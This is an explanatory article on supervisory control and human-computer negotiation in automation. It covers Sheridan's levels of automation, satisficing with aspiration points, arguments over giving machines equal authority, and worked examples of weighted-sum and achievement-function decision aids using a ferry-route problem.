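# Negotiation between humans and automation: combining what is feasible with what is preferred

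## What is supervisory control, and what would negotiation change?

In supervisory control, a person plans the work, then instructs, monitors and interrupts the computer that does the direct controlling. Pilots work this way when they give the autopilot a course, as do operators of power and chemical plants. Negotiation is a proposed alternative in which the person and the computer exchange proposals and replies, and either can change the outcome, until they reach a solution both can accept. The argument for negotiation is that the computer can calculate which solutions are possible, while the person knows which are worth having.

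How to divide tasks between people and machines is one of the oldest questions in automation research. In *History and future of human-automation interaction*, Janssen, Donker and colleagues reviewed fifty years of articles from one journal in the field and listed it among the "evergreen" themes. Supervisory control is an influential answer to this question, and negotiation can be understood only by comparison with it.

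### Five roles and two computers

The word "supervisory" comes from the management of people. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) applied this analogy to machines in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, and divided the human supervisor's work into five roles.

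Planning means deciding what the computer should control automatically, which subgoals it should pursue and when it should shut down. Teaching, which the workshop called instructing, means programming that plan into the computer. During normal operation, the supervisor monitors the system and occasionally adjusts a set point, the target value that an automatic controller is meant to hold. Intervening means interrupting the automatic process to stop a task, handle an emergency manually or make a repair. Learning means using this experience to improve the next plan. Monitoring and adjusting repeat in a quick loop, an intervention sends the supervisor back to teaching after a longer interval, and learning feeds into planning only after the longest.

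In the workshop's account, a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" is a supervisor, even though a lift needs hardly any communication between person and machine. The textbook chapter *Automation* gives the example of drivers of semi-autonomous cars, who now also have the role of intervening because the car may hand back control on stretches it cannot manage.

Thomas Sheridan, the MIT professor of engineering and applied psychology who chaired the workshop, drew the arrangement as a series of diagrams in a report to the US Navy the same year, *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984). He began with a person connected directly to a physical process, put a computer between them, and then split the computer in two. One half, the human-interactive computer, is with the operator. It takes commands in something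 close to human language and displays what is going on. The other half, the task-interactive computer, is with the machinery, where it repeatedly reads the sensors and moves the motors and valves, many times between one human command and the next. Sheridan compared task-interactive computers to "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed robots". Distance, delay or a narrow communication channel separates the two halves, and one human-interactive computer can serve many task-interactive ones.

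(Sheridan's list in that report has six roles, because noticing that the machine has failed or finished gets an entry of its own. A summary from HFES, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, also has six, with diagnosis as the extra one. Nothing below depends on the count.)

In the diagram, the supervisor learns about the process and acts on it only through the computer. Another diagram in the same report further divides the human-interactive computer into a part that passes on commands and a part that answers questions and gives advice. Sheridan likened the advisory part, the decision aid, to an organisation's policy staff and the commanding part to its production staff. Supervisory control therefore had a place for advice from early on, which is relevant to how new negotiation is.

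### Ten levels of automation

A supervisor can delegate a little or a lot. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, proposed a scale for this. They wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, according to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, and they never meant the scale as guidance for designers. Engineers usually reproduce it in a shortened form, as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, do. In paraphrase:

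1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. The computer cuts the options down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation once the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts and reports only when asked.
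9. The computer acts and reports only if its program decides to.
10. The computer acts alone and disregards the person.

The computer's share of the decision rises from level 1 to level 10. The scale covers very little of what each side tells the other. Levels 2 to 4 cover how many options the person sees, and levels 7 to 9 cover whether a report follows the action. The scale has no level at which the person tells the computer what an outcome is worth, or at which the computer explains that a request is impossible and how far it is from being feasible.

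The Patriot air-defence missile system shows how much this leaves out. In automatic mode, it engages incoming ballistic missiles unless an operator objects within a short time, which puts it at about level 6. Hawley and colleagues report that Patriot units in this mode successfully engaged Iraqi missiles in both Gulf wars, but also fired on friendly forces an unacceptable number of times because the system had misclassified what it was tracking. The level is the same in both cases, since it indicates only that the operator had a veto, not whether anything on the screen gave the operator a reason to use it.

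The 1978 original ran to three pages and was more detailed than the list. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that it broke each level down into functions: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling. Only the human could request options, and only the computer could tell. The table's title also limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", so it did not cover a long exchange in which each reply changes the next request. Critics have gone much further, but this section relies only on that gap in the vocabulary.

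### What is possible and what is wanted

Describing such an exchange requires a few terms from decision theory, and a small example from *Satisficing Decision-Making in Supervisory Control* (Charny and Sheridan, 1986) illustrates most of them. An operator must choose between actions A and B. Each leads to a particular pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi), and temperature, in degrees Fahrenheit. The operator wants the pressure high and the temperature low.

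| Action | Pressure (higher is better) | Temperature (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300 psi | 245 F |
| B, as printed | 130 psi | 400 F |
| B, altered here | 130 psi | 200 F |

The case Charny and Sheridan present as a conflict between two objectives contains no conflict as printed, because action A has both the higher pressure and the lower temperature. An operator who wants high pressure and low temperature would choose A and give up nothing. Changing B's temperature from 400 F to 200 F creates the intended conflict. A then offers 170 psi more pressure than B but is 45 degrees hotter, and the operator has to decide whether the extra pressure is worth the extra heat.

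Pressure and temperature are attributes, measurable properties used to judge a solution. The feasible set contains every solution that satisfies all the constraints, whether they come from physics, the fuel supply or a safety rule. Here it contains only A and the altered B. Feasibility knowledge is knowing which solutions are in the set. In a real plant, working this out takes calculation, which the computer is good at.

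One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. A dominates the printed B, since 300 is more than 130 and 245 is less than 400. The Pareto set consists of the feasible solutions that no other feasible solution dominates, so improving on one attribute means doing worse on another. A and the altered B both belong to it. To eliminate dominated options, a computer needs to know only whether the operator prefers more or less of each attribute.

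Choosing within the Pareto set requires preference knowledge, which covers the outcomes a person wants and what they would give up for them. Charny and Sheridan expect two people facing the same Pareto set to choose differently, and the same person may also choose differently when the job changes. Someone weighing speed against accuracy in a robot arm will want one arm for a dangerous site and another for moving bulky goods in a warehouse, even when choosing from the same catalogue.

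Charny and Sheridan considered it impractical to extract the operator's preferences once, write them down as a formula (a utility function) and let the computer maximise it. The questioning is tedious, and gets worse with every added attribute. People often have no settled view about outcomes far from the ones they end up choosing among. Their preferences also change as they get to know the system. Sheridan wrote more bluntly in the 1984 report that "to talk of optimal control is mostly nonsense" with real people and real processes.

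As an alternative, both reports consider satisficing, which means searching until a solution is good enough, without trying to prove it the best. Sheridan credits the idea to the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon. The search starts from an aspiration point, the combination of attribute values a person asks for, whether or not it is feasible. In the altered example, an operator might ask for 300 psi at 200 F. No action delivers that, but the request can succeed after a relaxation, a loosening of one or more requirements. A will do if the operator accepts 245 F, and B will do if the operator accepts 130 psi. The joint solution is the one the person and computer finally settle on.

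Nobody needs a computer to choose between two actions. Charny and Sheridan also describe a crop-dusting pilot who must plan a round trip over a map of fields, keeping danger, fuel and time low and the value of the dusting high. Each square of the map and each move between squares contributes to those totals. The pilot may be able to judge a single move without knowing the totals for thousands of complete routes. The computer can calculate those totals, but it cannot determine how much extra danger is worth accepting to dust one more field.

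### Four differences

| | Supervisory control | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts | The person | Either side |
| What is communicated | Commands in one direction, status reports and advice in the other | Proposals and replies about what is possible and what is wanted |
| Who may revise the goal | The person | Either side may propose a revision |
| Who ends the exchange | The person, or at high levels of automation the computer | Both, on a solution each can accept |

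Johnson and colleagues infer from the 1978 table that the human always initiates, since only the human can request options. In a negotiation, the computer could open the exchange, for instance by reporting that the cooling water has run low and that this morning's target pressure can no longer be reached, but a slightly lower one can. Roboticists already called part of this mixed-initiative interaction, in which either the person or the machine can begin a piece of the work.

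Sheridan and Hennessy describe goals passing down through a control system and resources and limitations passing up. Under supervision, the operator may well discover a limit only when execution falters or by happening to ask the right question. Under negotiation, the computer reports the limit in reply to the goal, before anything has moved. For example, it might reply that 300 psi is not available at 200 F but is available at 245 F. The operator may answer that 45 degrees is too large an increase, which the computer could not have worked out.

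Supervisory control and negotiation differ most in how the goal is set. Sheridan and Hennessy place two parts of a system on different levels of a hierarchy when control passes between them in only one direction, so a supervisor and a supervised computer are unequal by definition. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a survey of the field from 1940 to 1985, Sheridan (2020) has the supervisor specify "goals and constraints" and calls the remote robot a "slave". The survey also suggests that deciding what is good may be the last role left to people. Negotiation can leave that role with people, but it lets the computer propose a relaxation that nobody asked for, which may lead the person to change the goal.

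Negotiation also ends differently from supervision. A supervisor ends the exchange by approving, stopping the machine or taking over. At level 6 it can also end because the time for a veto runs out, and from level 7 up the computer has acted before the person hears anything. In a negotiation, the solution has to be acceptable to both the person and the computer, though the computer "accepts" it only in the sense that it satisfies every constraint the computer holds. The contrast can be made precise with concepts from the theory of computation, which Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* to separate three kinds of human involvement: trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end of the process, and highly involved interaction. They model the single action on a many-one reduction, in which a program may put one question to an outside source and must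 take the answer as its result. They model involved interaction on a Turing reduction, in which the program may ask many questions and use each answer in framing the next. Approving or vetoing a finished plan, as at levels 5 and 6, looks like the single question, while negotiation needs many questions.

Supervisory control and negotiation are less distinct in practice than in the table. Sheridan's supervisory computer included a decision aid, and an operator who asks it ten questions and changes the target after each answer is already close to negotiating. For full negotiation, the computer would also have to make counter-proposals unasked and be able to reopen a goal the operator thought was settled.

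### Other things called negotiation

The main difficulty in negotiation between an operator and a computer is that each lacks information the other has. In everyday use, the word suggests a buyer and a seller, whose interests are opposed, at least over the price, and who each do better by hiding how far they would go. The computer in the pressure example gains nothing from a hotter or cooler vessel, so it has no such limit to hide. An operator who hid a dislike of heat would only get a worse solution.

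Some software bargains with third parties for its user, such as a program that bargains with suppliers over a delivery. The relation between the user and the program may well still be plain supervisory control, in which the user sets a price limit, the program bargains, and the user approves or rejects the deal. It would become negotiation in the sense meant here if the program reported that no supplier will deliver by Friday at that price but that Monday is possible, and prompted the user to say how much the three days are worth.

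## Who proposed negotiation, and what is the argument for it?

No single person clearly originated the idea of negotiation. In 1960, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider described computers as partners in thinking. In the 1980s, Sheridan worked out most of the argument for exchanging knowledge of what is possible and what is wanted. In 2022, the control engineer Simon Rothfuß explicitly argued for giving the computer equal authority, though someone may have done so before him. Sheridan accepted nearly all the premises but still kept the person in charge, so the argument for exchanging knowledge does not by itself justify equal authority.

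### From symbiosis to dialog

Licklider published "Man-Computer Symbiosis" in March 1960. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, and his example was an insect that lives in the fig tree as a larva and pollinates the tree in turn. Sheridan summarised the paper in his keynote to a 1988 workshop at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. *1988 Workshop on Human-Machine Symbiotic Systems Proceedings* (Parker and Weisbin, 1989) contains the full keynote. According to Sheridan, Licklider wanted computers to "participate in formulation and real time thinking", and foresaw languages for teaching a computer goals instead of spelling out a course of action, though the goals would still come from the person.

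Sheridan's own contribution starts from the different information that the computer and the user have. In the 1984 report to the US Navy, Sheridan describes a computer that holds every constraint as an equation. Some constraints are absolute limits on time, money, force or energy, and others are trade-offs that the laws of nature impose between them. The computer can use these equations to work out which combinations of attributes are unachievable. At first it has no information about which achievable combinations the user would like. Sheridan adds that the user usually doesn't know this explicitly either, since a user who did could simply pick the best available combination.

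Sheridan credits the satisficing aid in that report to the systems analyst Andrzej Wierzbicki and colleagues. In their 1982 version, the user names an aspiration point and the computer returns an achievable one.

By 1988 Sheridan was calling the relation between operator and computer a "dialog". His keynote lists seven activities that an operator and a remote robot's computer have to communicate about, and in each, either side can query and advise the other. When they set objectives, the computer's model covers the Pareto set, and the person states the limits they will accept and makes the final choice. Sheridan thought this choice might be "the ultimate reason to retain human operators in complex systems", because everything else might eventually be automated, though he doubted that automation would ever get that far.

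This is close to negotiation, with two reservations. Sheridan classed setting objectives, like strategic planning, as an off-line activity, separate from the on-line work of monitoring and control. The computer could interrupt during operation, but he did not describe this as reopening the objectives. He also gave the choice of trade-offs as a reason to keep people, which is a claim about people's role and implies nothing about the computer's standing. He remarked only that the question of whether the person or the computer should have ultimate control, and when, was "politically tricky".

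The other participants were more cautious about partnership than the workshop's title suggests. Parker and Weisbin report that many of the 38 researchers disliked the dictionary definition of symbiosis as "mutual dependence". One suggested alternative was "synergy", in which two parties achieve something neither could achieve individually. Negotiation has much the same aim, a solution that neither side would have found alone. At least one participant thought even synergy was too much to require, since a machine that takes over distasteful work is already useful. Opinion leaned towards ultimate human control, and the opposing view was that the automation should sometimes take control. Parker and Weisbin's summary records no proposal for equal authority.

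### The case for equal authority

The language of partnership remained in use after the workshop. In *Human-Automation Coordination Mediated by Reciprocal Sociality*, Sawaragi (2002) wanted designers to make human and computer subsystems cooperate with each other, with the user taking a more active part. Such cooperation can still leave the final decision to one side.

*Human-machine Symbiosis* (2021) explicitly combines symbiosis with negotiation. It deals with people and machines that are physically coupled, for example because they handle the same object. In its scheme, the person and the machine each interpret the situation and predict how they will behave together, and then they negotiate the decision. The paper cites work published the same year by Rothfuß and four colleagues as "first realizations" of such negotiation.

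Rothfuß (2022) gives the argument at length in *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making*, his doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. He calls an interaction "emancipated" when the human and the machine have equal authority, meaning an equal right to act. Authority is separate from ability, which is how far an agent can do the task without help. The law usually gives the human more authority, but Rothfuß notes that electronic stability control in cars already gives the machine more.

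Rothfuß's main example is a highly automated car that receives information from other vehicles about the traffic ahead. If the driver always has the last word, they may override the car's well-founded objection to a manoeuvre. They may also have too little information to decide well, or too much to process. Putting the car in charge reverses the problem, because a blocked sensor can leave the driver with the better view. Rothfuß concludes that each side should be able to try to convince the other until they agree, provided both are about equally good at making the decision on their own. He also lets people switch the automation off, so the two sides are equal during the negotiation but not in deciding whether it takes place.

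Rothfuß also objects to supervision itself. People who only watch an automated system lose track of the situation and react poorly when its performance drops, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Bringing the person back into the decisions should help, but that does not by itself require equality between the person and the automation, since a person who made all the decisions would also be in the loop.

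The car's automation in this example ranks the manoeuvres itself, so it can disagree with the driver about which of two possible manoeuvres is better. Sheridan's computer has constraints but no ranking of the achievable outcomes until the user supplies one. Equal authority matters much more in the car than when the computer is only reporting that 300 psi is not available at 200 F.

### Four premises

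The argument for the exchange is spread over Sheridan's reports and his work with Charny. Put together, it has four premises:

1. A computer can calculate which solutions the physical limits allow.
2. People cannot state a complete utility function in advance.
3. People do not know at the start what is achievable.
4. People's preferences take shape as they see what is available.

Therefore, neither the computer nor the person can solve the problem alone, because the computer has no basis for choosing among the options and the person does not know what they are.

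Whether a computer can calculate the limits correctly depends on the quality of its model. In 1984, Sheridan measured a model's knowledge by how far it narrows down the possibilities. A model that settles on one of 4 equally likely states has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of knowledge, and one that settles on one of 16 has log₂ 16 = 4 bits, whether or not that state is the true one. He treated agreement with the truth as a separate quantity, which he called calibration, so a computer can be very specific about the feasible set and still be wrong about it.

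People also have information about feasibility that the computer lacks. Charny and Sheridan admit that engineers cannot model some systems accurately enough for control, and that operators then use their judgement to trim the controls. Their crop-dusting pilot might know of a new power line missing from the map. Saying that the computer determines what is possible and the person decides what is wanted is therefore a simplification, even if facts and values separate cleanly. This strengthens the case for letting the person question the limits the computer sets, and weakens any argument for treating those limits as final.

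A person choosing from a long list of alternatives needs some back-and-forth with the computer because nobody can take in the whole list at once. Not knowing what is achievable doesn't by itself require negotiation, since the computer could calculate the Pareto set and print it for the person to pick from, which works well when there are only two actions. Charny and Sheridan ask what to do when the set contains 100 alternatives, each with several attributes. They treat this as a problem of communication between person and computer that mathematics cannot settle without the person.

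A deeper reason for repeating the exchange is that operators form preferences during it. Charny and Sheridan aim to help the operator decide "what he wants in light of what is available". In the pressure example, the operator may never have considered what 45 degrees are worth until the computer replies that 300 psi means 245 F. The argument depends heavily on this premise, but Charny and Sheridan offer little evidence for it. They write that an operator's preferences "could drift with time" as the operator adapts to the system, which is plausible but is an assumption of their set-up, not a finding.

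Even if all four premises are true, they support an exchange of knowledge but not equal authority. In *Automation*, his short statement for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Sheridan agrees that people and machines do better together than either does alone, but says this usually means the human acts as supervisor. The argument for equal authority needs a further premise, such as Rothfuß's claim that a human leader will sometimes override a machine that is right. Only experiments can settle that claim, because it is about how people behave when they are in charge.

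### Should the computer ask for preferences first?

Of the argument's premises, decision analysts are most likely to reject the claim that people cannot state a utility function in advance. They have methods for eliciting such functions, and both Charny and Sheridan, and Sheridan writing alone, refer readers to *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, the 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. If these methods work, one interview at the start makes negotiation unnecessary.

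The usual method relies on imaginary lotteries. In the altered pressure example, action A gives 300 psi at 245 F and action B gives 130 psi at 200 F. The analyst assigns a utility of 1 to the best imaginable combination, 300 psi at 200 F, and a utility of 0 to the worst, 130 psi at 245 F. The analyst then describes a lottery between these two combinations and asks the operator what chance of getting the best one would make the lottery as good as having A for certain. The analyst asks the same question about B. If the operator answers 60% for A and 50% for B, their utilities are 0.6 and 0.5, and the computer should choose A.

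Even in this small example, the operator has to imagine gambling for 300 psi at 200 F, which the plant cannot deliver. Sheridan objected that people find it very hard to answer a rapid series of questions about situations far from anything they want, particularly when the questions are posed as lotteries. He called many of the techniques theoretically rigorous but "empirical disasters". A search that starts from aspiration points avoids both lotteries and comparisons of unrealistic outcomes.

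Of Charny and Sheridan's three objections to eliciting the function first, the tedium of the questioning is the easiest to answer. If each attribute has five levels, two attributes give 25 combinations, and the four attributes of the crop-dusting problem give 5⁴ = 625. Decision analysts do not ask about all 625. If the attributes contribute independently, they can write the utility as a weighted sum,

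U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₄u₄,

where each u scores one attribute and each k is its weight. The analyst then needs only four curves and four weights. This is a strong assumption, but Charny and Sheridan make a weaker one of the same kind, namely that the pilot always wants less fuel use and less danger, whatever the values of the other attributes.

Their point about unsettled preferences is harder to answer. If people have clear views only about outcomes near the best one, nobody can limit the questions to those outcomes without already knowing the best one, which the questions were meant to find. Negotiation avoids this problem by starting from a rough request and revising it.

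Charny and Sheridan also expected operators' preferences to keep changing, because learning a complex system takes a long time. A stored formula for those preferences would therefore go out of date. They concluded that classical decision theory was "more a provider of spiritual guidance than a practical tool".

A decision analyst can reply that careful elicitation protects people from their own inconsistency. Suppose the pressure vessel has a third setting, C, with 210 psi at 220 F. An operator at B accepts an offer to move to C, because 80 psi more is worth 20 degrees. The operator then accepts an offer to move to A, because 90 psi more is worth 25 degrees. But when asked to compare A and B directly, the operator says that 45 degrees is too much for 170 psi and chooses B. The operator now prefers C to B, A to C, and B to A. No utility function can produce this pattern, and the operator's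 final setting depends on the order in which the computer offers the options. An interview that included all three comparisons would reveal the inconsistency before anyone operated the plant.

This can happen within a minute, so Charny and Sheridan cannot dismiss it as a change of taste. It is also a problem for their goal, which is to bring the operator close to the maximum of the operator's utility function without determining the function. That goal assumes that there is a maximum to approach.

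Another advantage of a written function is that other people can read it. Sheridan noted in 1984 that operators have to reconcile what they want with what a boss or co-worker wants or a regulation requires. A manager or regulator can inspect a table of weights in advance, but would have to reconstruct an operator's trade-offs from a series of exchanges. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, Sheridan also concedes that a decision aid needs some basis for ranking options, and that leaving the criteria open makes the whole system "essentially impossible to analyze and evaluate". He presents this as a dilemma without resolving it, and notes that psychologists' research had cast doubt on classical utility theory.

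Which side has the better case depends mostly on the kind of decision. Charny and Sheridan were writing about operators who make frequent decisions under time pressure, and a long interview about lotteries is a poor way for such operators to start. For a single large decision, such as where to build an airport, the interview takes little effort compared with the project, and there is time to check the answers for consistency.

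The two approaches also overlap more than the dispute suggests. Users of Wierzbicki's aid state which direction of each attribute is an improvement and roughly how important each attribute is. Their answers form a crude utility function that applies near the current request. A negotiating computer could also record the operator's answers and point out that someone who prefers A to C and C to B has given a reason to prefer A to B. That would add some of the decision analyst's protection without the interview, but the computer would have to ask about the person's preferences as well as report the plant's limits.

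## How are feasibility and preference exchanged, step by step?

The person asks for a combination of attribute values, the computer offers the closest solution available, and the person accepts it or asks for something else. *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (Wierzbicki, 1980) models this loop on an office. A boss sets targets for several attributes, and the staff check whether the targets are attainable and return with a detailed plan. The boss accepts the plan or sends it back with new targets. Boss and staff must agree on what counts as an improvement in each attribute, such as using less fuel, but they may disagree about how much fuel a saved hour is worth. The staff never propose a dominated plan. In a computer aid, the user is the boss, and a mathematical model of the problem and a program that searches it do the staff's work.

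The mathematics of the exchange therefore originally described a hierarchy. Wierzbicki proves that the boss "fully controls" the organisation, meaning that the boss can get any Pareto-optimal plan by changing the targets. Anyone who wants the computer to be an equal partner has to add that equality to the model.

### The procedure

1. The computer works out the Pareto set and shows the person the best and worst value of each attribute within it.
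2. The person states an aspiration point.
3. The computer reports whether the request is attainable. If it isn't, the computer offers the nearest Pareto solution. If the request was too modest, it offers something better.
4. The person accepts the offer, or revises the request by changing the aspiration point or by setting a firm limit.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the person is satisfied. The last offer is the joint solution.

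In large problems, the computer can skip the full Pareto set and calculate one solution per request, using only estimates of the ranges. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a program that works this way and takes requests in ordinary language. In a food delivery demonstration, the user first asked for a balance between cost and delivery time, and the program offered 36 minutes for 9,000 euros. The user then asked for about 30 minutes and got 34 minutes for 25,000 euros. That was too expensive, so the user asked for something in between, got 35 minutes for 14,000 euros, and saved that solution.

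The user never had to say what a minute was worth. The procedure's only stopping rule is the user's own satisfaction. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki (1988) report in *Aspiration Based Decision Analysis and Support* that users of their programs usually stopped once they had learned enough about the problem, and seldom used a feature that would have guided them to a single best solution.

Lewandowski and Wierzbicki cite a mathematical guarantee for anyone who does want such guidance. If the person's preferences eventually settle, and the person compares two offers wrongly less than half the time, a program that keeps moving the aspiration point in the preferred direction by smaller and smaller steps will end at the person's favourite solution, under some conditions on the shape of the preferences. The steps must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their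 squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The guarantee partly answers the worry that operators are inconsistent, because it allows for random mistakes, but it doesn't cover circular preferences, like those among the three pressure settings. Such methods also need many rounds, and decision makers are unwilling to answer long series of tiring questions.

### Five routes for a ferry

Suppose an electric ferry can cross a bay by five routes, and its captain wants to keep both time and energy low.

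| Route | Time (minutes) | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 90 |
| B | 25 | 70 |
| C | 31 | 62 |
| D | 40 | 40 |
| E | 35 | 75 |

Route E is slower than B and uses more energy, so B dominates it, as does C. The other four routes form the Pareto set, in which time runs from 20 to 40 minutes and energy from 40 to 90 kWh. The ranges are therefore 20 minutes and 50 kWh.

The computer now needs a formula that uses the captain's request to choose one of these routes. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) lists three questions about any such formula: whether it always gives a solution in the Pareto set, whether it can produce every solution in that set, and how the numbers the person supplies affect the result.

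### Weights and limits

Charny and Sheridan built an experimental decision aid called GraMAD, which let people state preferences as weights and as limits. The weights go into a sum:

F = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_M a_M

Each a is the value of one attribute, with a minus sign if less of it is better. Each w is that attribute's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The person can also set a limit C for each attribute. The computer then solves this problem:

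maximise F, subject to
- attribute i being at least Cᵢ, if more of it is better;
- attribute i being at most Cᵢ, if less of it is better.

For the ferry, less is better on both attributes, so maximising F means minimising the weighted sum of time and energy. It helps to put both on a scale from 0 (best in the Pareto set) to 1 (worst), because otherwise the meaning of a weight depends on the units. If w is the weight on time, the score to minimise is

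w × (time − 20)/20 + (1 − w) × (energy − 40)/50.

With equal weights, A scores 0.50, B 0.425, C 0.495 and D 0.50, so the computer recommends B.

As long as all the weights are positive, the recommended route is always in the Pareto set, since a dominating route would have a better score. But no choice of w selects C, even though C is in the set. A ferry that took route B on two crossings out of three and route D on the third would average 30 minutes and 60 kWh, which beats C's 31 minutes and 62 kWh on both attributes. This mixture therefore scores better than C whatever the weights are. Since its score is an average of the scores of B and D, at least one of those two must also score better than C.

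This is a poor reason to rule out C for a captain making a single crossing, because nobody can take two thirds of one route and a third of another. No real route dominates C, and a captain could reasonably prefer it.

Weights alone can miss Pareto solutions in other problems too. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki state the standard theorem that weights alone can reach every Pareto solution if the set of attainable attribute values is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. A short list of separate routes is not convex, and a continuous range of solutions may not be either. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) gives the example of a smooth trade-off curve that bulges away from the ideal point. Frommann tried 99 different weights in a weighted sum, and each led to one of the two ends of the curve.

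A small change in a weight can also change the result abruptly. When the ferry's weight on time rises from 0.44 to 0.45, the recommendation switches from D to B, which is 15 minutes faster.

If the captain also sets limits of 31 minutes and 62 kWh, C is the only route that meets both, so the computer must return it. Charny and Sheridan cite a theorem by Richard Soland, which implies that a suitable combination of weights and limits can produce any solution in the Pareto set. Limits alone are enough, because the person can set them to the desired solution's values.

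This guarantee has a practical weakness, which is that the captain must already know what C offers to set those exact limits. If the limits are too strict, no route meets them and the formula has no answer.

The direction of each limit also matters. Charny and Sheridan allow only a minimum on attributes where more is better and only a maximum on those where less is better, so any route that dominates an acceptable one is also acceptable. ParetoChat allows both kinds of limit on every attribute so that users can ask for something between two earlier offers, but Ceyhan warns that the result may be dominated. For instance, if the captain asked for a route that takes between 32 and 38 minutes, the only candidate would be E.

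### Aspiration points

Suppose the captain first asks for 24 minutes and 50 kWh, which no route offers. GraMAD treats these impossible limits as an aspiration point and searches for the closest alternative, using some measure of distance.

Wierzbicki's solution is the achievement function, a score that depends on the aspiration point itself. He defined a whole class of these functions. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, give a simple one for attributes that the person wants to keep low. For each attribute, first calculate the scaled shortfall

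d = (value offered − value requested) / scale.

The score of a solution is then

S = (largest d) + ε × (sum of all d),

where ε is a very small positive number. The computer offers the solution with the lowest S.

The ferry route scores below use the ranges of 20 minutes and 50 kWh as scales and leave out the tiny ε term for now. A dash means the route meets the request on that attribute.

| Route | Shortfall in time | Shortfall in energy | Larger of the two |
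|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40/50 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 1/20 = 0.05 | 20/50 = 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 7/20 = 0.35 | 12/50 = 0.24 | 0.35 |
| D | 16/20 = 0.80 | – | 0.80 |

The computer offers C, the route that no weighting could select.

The ε term breaks ties. A sixth route might take 31 minutes, like C, but use 64 kWh. C dominates it, but both have a largest shortfall of 0.35, so without the ε term the computer might offer the worse route. The shortfalls sum to 0.59 for C and 0.63 for the sixth route, so even a tiny ε ranks C above it.

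The captain can also tell from the largest shortfall whether the request was realistic. If it is positive even for the best route, the request is unattainable. If it is zero for that route, the request is just attainable, and if it is negative, the ferry can do better than the captain asked on every attribute.

Ogryczak and Lahoda contrast this with goal programming, an older and widely taught method that minimises the deviation from the requested values. Suppose the captain, knowing little about the routes, asks for 35 minutes and 75 kWh. Route E matches this exactly, so goal programming that penalises deviations in both directions returns E. With the achievement function, E scores 0 and C scores −0.20, so the computer offers C. Despite the modest request, the captain gets a route that is 4 minutes faster and uses 13 kWh less than E.

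The captain also gains nothing by exaggerating both requests equally. Barbati and Greco (2026) point out in *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression* that many aspiration points produce the same ranking. If the captain asks for 20 minutes and 40 kWh, the best conceivable values, each request becomes stricter by a fifth of its range. Every route's largest shortfall rises by 0.20, so C still comes first. To get a different offer, the captain has to change the balance between the two requests.

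The three formulas compare as follows on the textbook's questions.

| Formula | Always gives a Pareto solution? | Can reach all of them? | What the person adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes, with positive weights | For certain only if the attainable values form a convex set | Weights |
| Weighted sum with limits | Yes, if any solution meets the limits | Yes | Weights and limits |
| Achievement function | Yes | Yes, for a finite list and a small enough ε | Aspiration point |

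### From a wish to a requirement

The captain decides that C's 31 minutes is too long, because the ferry has to cross within 28. Changing the aspiration point to 28 minutes and 50 kWh doesn't help. The largest shortfall is now 0.80 for A, 0.40 for B, 0.24 for C and 0.60 for D, and the computer offers C again because its figure is the smallest. An aspiration is only a wish, so it doesn't rule out C, which misses it by three minutes.

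The captain therefore has to state 28 minutes as a limit. Only A and B meet it. A needs 90 kWh and B needs 70, so B is the least-energy answer. If the captain accepts B, it becomes the joint solution.

Ogryczak and Lahoda describe a way to state wishes and requirements together. For each attribute, the person gives an aspiration level, which is what they would like, and a reservation level, which is what they need. The score for an attribute is 0 at the aspiration level and 1 at the reservation level, and it rises more steeply beyond that. Suppose the captain would like 24 minutes and 50 kWh but needs to stay within 28 minutes and 75 kWh. B's scores are 1/4 = 0.25 for time and 20/25 = 0.80 for energy. Every other route misses at least one requirement and so has a score above 1, so the computer offers B straight away. The drawback is that the captain has to come up with four numbers at the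 start, when even two might be hard.

### How far a number can move before the advice changes

People find weights hard to interpret. A captain may feel that time matters somewhat more than energy without knowing whether this means weighting time at 55% or 70%. Sensitivity analysis shows whether the difference would change the computer's recommendation. For each weight, GraMAD displayed the lowest and highest values that would leave the recommendation unchanged.

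For the ferry, the range follows from comparing B with its rivals. On the scale from 0 to 1, B's score is 0.6 − 0.35w, A's is 1 − w and D's is w. A overtakes B when

1 − w < 0.6 − 0.35w, which means w > 0.62,

and D overtakes B when

w < 0.6 − 0.35w, which means w < 0.44.

The computer therefore recommends B for any weight on time between 0.44 and 0.62. A captain unsure whether to use 0.50 or 0.60 gets the same recommendation either way, but one unsure between 0.55 and 0.70 still has to decide, because the recommendation changes at 0.62. Once the 28-minute limit has removed D, the computer recommends B for every weight below 0.62.

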